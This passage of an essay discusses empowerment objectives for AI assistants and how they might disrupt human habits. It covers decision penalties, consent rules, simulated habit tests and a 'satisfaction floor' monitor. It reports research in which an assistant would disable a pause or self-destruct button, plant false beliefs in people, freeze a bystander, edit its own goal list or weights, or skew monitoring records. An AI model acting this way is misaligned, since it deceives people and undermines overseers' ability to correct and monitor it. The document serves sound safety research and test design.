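Slips of action still reduce the benefit of a habit. Suppose only locking the door is a habit, so that one task always goes without attention and her score is −0.59 bits. If she then forms a bus habit too, she has attention for everything else on mornings when she wants the bus. When she wants another route, she is as short of attention as before, and 20% of the time she ends up on the bus anyway. Her score still rises to −0.12 bits, whereas the same slips lowered it by 0.45 bits in the earlier example without attention limits. The bus habit would lower her score only if she ended up on the bus on more than 64% of the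 mornings when she wanted another route.

Heitzig and Potham's model has most of the parts for this, though no explicit limit on attention. It includes a habitual default, and how consistently a person picks the better option can vary with the situation. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant might estimate this consistency from observations, and they cite research that classifies mental workload from brain recordings. A designer could make the consistency fall with each unpracticed task the person has to handle at once. The assistant would then have a reason to keep her in situations where she chooses well, and she is more able to choose well when her morning runs mostly on habit.

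The result depends on the accuracy of the model. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behavior. An assistant that overestimated the rider's attention would predict no harm from removing her cues.

The measure also weights all goals equally, so it can penalize a tablet habit for slips on a day that comes once in ten years. As a possible correction, Heitzig and Potham mention replacing the sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each one. The tablet habit that sometimes overrode her wishes would then raise her score by 0.34 bits instead of lowering it by 0.15. But the assistant would again have to infer what she wants. If it learned the weights from her travel log, it would put nearly all the weight on the bus and have little reason to keep her bicycle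 in working order.

### What Heitzig and Potham expect of their objective

Heitzig and Potham derive some of their predictions from small mathematical models and present others as hypotheses. They expect an assistant that maximizes human goal-attainment power to offer many options, but not an overwhelming number.

They also expect it to ask for confirmation. In their model, a person orders one of two actions and then has to confirm the order a set number of times before the assistant obeys. If she makes a mistake 10% of the time and discounts each step by a factor of 0.99, one confirmation is best. Her capability for each goal is 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two. A confirmation would help a rider who orders a taxi by mistake, but the calculation assumes that her errors are independent. If she has learned to tap "yes" without reading, the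 confirmation delays her without catching the mistake.

Another model concerns a button that pauses the assistant. For someone who has plenty of power with or without its help, the assistant prefers leaving the button enabled to disabling it roughly when

$$p \, \gamma_r \, d < 1$$

Here *p* is the probability that she pauses the assistant whenever she can, γ<sub>r</sub> is the assistant's discount factor, and *d* is the number of bits of power its help gives her. With γ<sub>r</sub> close to 1, an assistant that adds 2 bits would tolerate a pause probability of up to about 50%, while one that adds 10 bits would tolerate only about 10%. An assistant that had taken over much of someone's day would therefore have more reason to stop her from pausing it. Heitzig and Potham also find that the assistant would usually disable a button that would permanently destroy it.

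Heitzig and Potham hypothesize that the assistant would tend to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, because people plan around what they expect others to do. This could presumably protect a household's fixed breakfast time. They also hypothesize that the assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate ones would leave them less able to reach their goals. For example, if everyone in the rider's office would stop washing up if they knew that the others didn't, the assistant might tell each of them that the others always do. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging this by penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other and what the assistant's own model predicts.

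There is little experimental evidence. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging as a test of helpfulness, but it did not test whether the robot would disrupt routines, because the simulated person had none.

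### Charging for decisions

An assistant could keep effective empowerment as its score but subtract a penalty for each decision the person has to make. Suppose the rider thinks about her route on 3% of mornings. The disruption described earlier, which cut her use of the bus from 97% to 55%, would raise her effective empowerment by 1.47 bits a morning. If it also forced her to think about her route every morning, it would add 0.97 decisions a morning. Disrupting her would then lower the assistant's score if the penalty were above about 1.5 bits per decision.

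With the same penalty of 1.5 bits per decision, the assistant would gain by taking every two-way choice away from her, because a choice between two options is worth at most 1 bit. She would keep her choice among four projects at work, which is worth 2 bits, unless the penalty rose above 2. A single penalty high enough to protect her commute would therefore remove most of her small decisions, including ones she enjoys. The designer would need different penalties for different parts of her life.

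The result also depends on what counts as a decision. If the assistant counted only mornings when she changed her route, the small disruption that cut her use of the bus from 97% to 85% would add 0.61 bits for only 0.12 extra decisions, and the penalty per decision would have to exceed 5 bits to prevent the disruption. But that count would be too low, because once the bus is unreliable she has to check every morning, even when she ends up taking it.

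The objective has to penalize the time and effort that deciding takes, which an assistant can observe only indirectly. Penalizing policy complexity would not work, because someone who tosses a coin every morning has a complexity of 0. A penalty for consulting one's goals has the same weakness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite InfoBot, a training method that penalizes the information an agent's actions carry about its goal, so that the agent learns defaults it can reuse. A habit would incur almost no penalty, since it barely depends on the current goal, but neither would a random choice.

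Someone also has to decide how much weight the objective gives to the burden of choosing. If the designer sets one weight for everybody, it will be too high for people who like choosing and too low for people who find it exhausting. If the assistant estimates the weight from behavior, it can't tell from the log whether the rider always takes the bus out of contentment or out of a strong dislike of deciding. An assistant that could adjust the estimate itself would have a reason to pick whatever weight made its score highest.

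The person could set it herself without thinking in bits, by telling the assistant never to make her think about the commute and always to leave the projects to her. This is the most defensible arrangement, but it amounts to asking for her preferences. It also relies on her foresight. Someone who hands over meal planning in a busy month may not notice a year later that she no longer decides what to eat.

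### Counting an ordinary morning as a goal

Goal-attainment power can protect a routine directly if "the morning goes as usual" is one of the possible goals. In Heitzig and Potham's main theory, a goal is a set of situations, such as being on the bus. But a routine also involves an order of events, and the rider can be on the bus without having had her coffee first.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a goal as a set of whole trajectories instead, with "eat an apple after finishing the coffee" as one of their examples. The capability for such a goal is

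$$C(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_h^{\tau_g}\, \mathbf{1}(\xi \text{ satisfies } g)\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the trajectory ξ satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. The exponent τ<sub>g</sub> is the first step at which events so far guarantee that the goal will be satisfied. Heitzig and Potham reach a similar result in an appendix, where every finite continuation of events from the present can count as a possible goal.

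Suppose the rider's goals are the four routes and her usual morning, and she can achieve each with certainty and no discount. Her score is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If the assistant moves the coffee machine and her usual morning then works out only half the time, her score falls to log₂ 4.25 = 2.09 bits, so the assistant has a reason to leave the machine where it is. The extra goal doesn't lock her into the routine, because the score depends on whether she can have her usual morning, not on whether she chooses it. For example, a smoker's list can include both the usual morning and a morning without a cigarette.

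The protection weakens as the list grows. With 1,000 goals that can be achieved with certainty, moving the machine would lower the objective by about 0.001 bits, which almost any other benefit would outweigh. Discounting weakens the protection further, because the assistant cannot be sure that a morning went as usual until it is over. With five steps and a discount factor of 0.9 per step, even a perfectly reliable routine has a capability of only 0.59.

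The designer also has to define "as usual". A definition that includes the same mug and seat would count harmless variations as failures, while one that only requires her to reach work on time would let the assistant replace every step. Heitzig and Potham note that a list of goals is prone to distortion when some goals have many more variations than others, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could game the choice of goals. An assistant that could edit the list might add dozens of versions of the routine it found easiest to secure.

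Finally, the definition covers a limited period. An assistant could score the goal "as usual until Friday", but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues exclude goals with no end date, such as keeping up a routine for life.

### Asking before changing cues or taking over steps

A consent rule would require the assistant to ask before it moved objects, shifted alarms or alerts, changed what a screen shows, or took over a step that the person does now. The rule has to limit what the assistant may do, because if consent only added to the score, the assistant could ignore a refusal whenever disruption added enough bits to outweigh it. Heitzig and Potham describe a comparable limit for power, under which an assistant could help its user in the ordinary way, but only through actions that do not reduce people's long-term power.

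Asking for consent deals with the cases that scores handle worst, because a person's answer doesn't depend on an estimate of automaticity. The man who makes his wife's coffee can refuse a machine that would do it for him, without having to explain why or prove that making it isn't a habit. The smoker can ask for her cues to change.

The rule can still fail in several ways. An assistant that lets the bus pass lapse has changed no cue and taken over no step, so the rule must also cover tasks the assistant has stopped doing. Every request is an interruption, and frequent requests would teach people to agree automatically. Asking once for a clearly described change, with a date when the permission expires, would reduce both problems. The assistant could also ask when someone is tired, which makes her more likely to agree if agreeing is her habit, so the rule should let her reverse a decision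 later without any effort.

Some people cannot give useful consent. Someone with failing memory may agree to a new routine and later forget agreeing. The person who consents may also not be the one who loses a routine. If the wife asks for a coffee machine, her husband loses something he valued, even though the assistant followed its rule.

### The bystander experiments as a model for testing

Researchers could test these remedies in simulation before trying them on people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* offers a useful design, although it concerns harm to other people rather than to habits. Its small grid world contains a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. Walls and movable boxes limit where the user and bystander can go. Whenever either reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere.

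A program generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. In every layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment, measured three steps ahead, with its level under an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less than under the random assistant.

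| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two most capable kinds of assistant. The paper suggests that an assistant focused on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's future, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander. This hypothesis illustrates how much an assistant's behavior can depend on its model of the people around it.

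The researchers also watched recordings of the layouts with the greatest harm. In one, an assistant that could not pull boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user's goals never appeared in that corner, a kind of neglect that a consent rule could miss.

To reduce the harm, the researchers tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. The original objective had harmed the bystander in 106 of 110 further layouts. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. A designer who adds a term to protect routines should also expect to give something up, and should measure how much.

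None of these papers tests what an empowerment assistant does to a habit. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, the user and the bystander are programs that plan the shortest path to each new goal, and repetition does not change them. The simulated people of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues choose perfectly in a single step, and Heitzig and Potham's one experiment concerns a locked door.

### A test with simulated habits

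A test of habits needs simulated people who behave alike without the assistant. One could be a habitual user with attention for three of five morning tasks and habits for the other two, and another a planner with no habits but enough attention for all five. Both would finish every task on 77% of mornings. If an assistant removed the cues for the two habits, the planner would stay at 77% and the habitual user would fall to 21%. An equal decline in both would show that the assistant was bad at helping in general.

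The test should also include someone with a habit she wants to break and someone who takes the bus only because she has no alternative. An assistant that never changed anything would appear to perform perfectly if every simulated routine were a good one.

Habits in the simulation should strengthen with repetition and depend on cues. The researchers could let each person live alone for 200 simulated days, so that habits form before the assistant arrives. They would then copy the household. One copy would continue without an assistant, and the others would each receive an assistant with a different objective for 60 days. The researchers would then remove the assistants and run the simulation for at least 254 more days, the longest time Lally and colleagues estimated for forming a habit.

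The copy without an assistant is essential. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* used a random assistant as its reference, which makes sense for boxes in a grid. In a house, a random assistant would itself break habits by repeatedly moving the coffee machine, so a trained assistant could do much better and still leave the person worse off than if she had been alone.

On about one day in ten, the simulated person should want something unusual, such as cycling to work. Without such days, the test would miss slips of action and options that the assistant had quietly removed. The main results would be four comparisons with the copy that has no assistant.

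| Measure | What to record | What would suggest harm |
|---|---|---|
| Routine survival | Share of days on which the person wants the usual sequence and completes it | A fall for the habitual user but not the planner |
| Added decisions | Times per day when no habit applies and the person has to choose | A rise she did not ask for |
| Goals reached | Success on ordinary and unusual days, separately | A fall in success while the empowerment score rises |
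| Recovery after removal | Days until her success matches that of the copy without an assistant | Slow recovery, or none |

No single measure is enough. After a takeover, the person could reach every goal while the assistant was there but fail once it had gone, and only the recovery measure would detect this. Helping someone stop smoking would reduce routine survival, so researchers should compare that result with what the person wanted. They should also record whether the assistant had permission for each change.

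The researchers should vary what the assistant can do, from sending reminders to controlling devices to completing whole tasks. In the bystander experiments, harm did not always increase with the assistant's ability, so a safe result with a weak assistant would not guarantee a safe result with a strong one. Those experiments used 100 layouts per condition, which gave their percentages standard errors of up to 5 points. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two objectives would take roughly 400 separate layouts for each, or fewer if the researchers tested both objectives in the same households.

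The simulated person should not follow the same equations as the assistant's own model of people. Otherwise the assistant would understand her perfectly, and the test would miss the errors that matter most. Even a careful simulation contains only the kinds of habit its programmers thought of. Heitzig and Potham say their approach needs testing with real people and independent attempts to find its faults. For routines, testing could start with volunteers who know which cues the assistant may change and who can switch it off.

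### Monitoring an assistant in use

After release, designers would need a warning sign that they can calculate from ordinary logs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose what they call the satisfaction floor, a minimum for how much events reveal about people's goals. It needs two averages over many periods of use. One is the share of periods in which the person attains the goal she is pursuing, *P*. The other is the number of goals that come about in a period, intended or not, *K*. With *N* possible goals, *K*/*N* is the chance that a goal comes about by accident, and the floor is

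$$P \log_2 \frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P) \log_2 \frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

The formula compares success when people pursue a goal with success by chance. Suppose there are four goals, and people reach exactly one of them each period. The chance rate is then 25%. If people reach the goal they pursue 90% of the time, the floor is 1.37 bits. If success drops to 60%, the floor falls to 0.40 bits, and at 25% it is 0. A team that saw such a fall after an update would have good reason to investigate.

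The floor can be misleading when the success rate is low. If success dropped from 60% to 0, the floor would end slightly higher, at 0.42 bits, because an assistant that never delivers what people want still reveals something about what they want. Designers should therefore track both the success rate and the floor.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the floor for monitoring, not training. An assistant rewarded for a high reading could learn to influence the records, for example by steering people toward goals that are easy to attain. The reading also depends on correct labels. A program can check a log to see whether the rider caught the bus, but someone has to know whether she wanted to catch it.

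The floor works poorly for a person with one steady goal, because it assumes that each goal is equally likely and that a new one comes up in every period. If the rider always wants the bus and catches it on 95% of mornings, the formula gives a minimum of 1.63 bits. The true amount is 0, because an observer who knows that she always wants the bus learns nothing about her goal from seeing her on board. The error comes from the chance rate of 25%. Her goal is the same every day, so the outcome matches it on 95% of mornings whether or not she has any control over the outcome.

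The log would also look the same if the assistant had made the other three routes impossible, since she never tries them. Pooling many users with different goals comes closer to what the formula assumes, but the average could then hide a few people whose routines have collapsed. For someone like the rider, designers would learn more by measuring how often her mornings go the way she wants and occasionally asking her whether she could still get to work another way.
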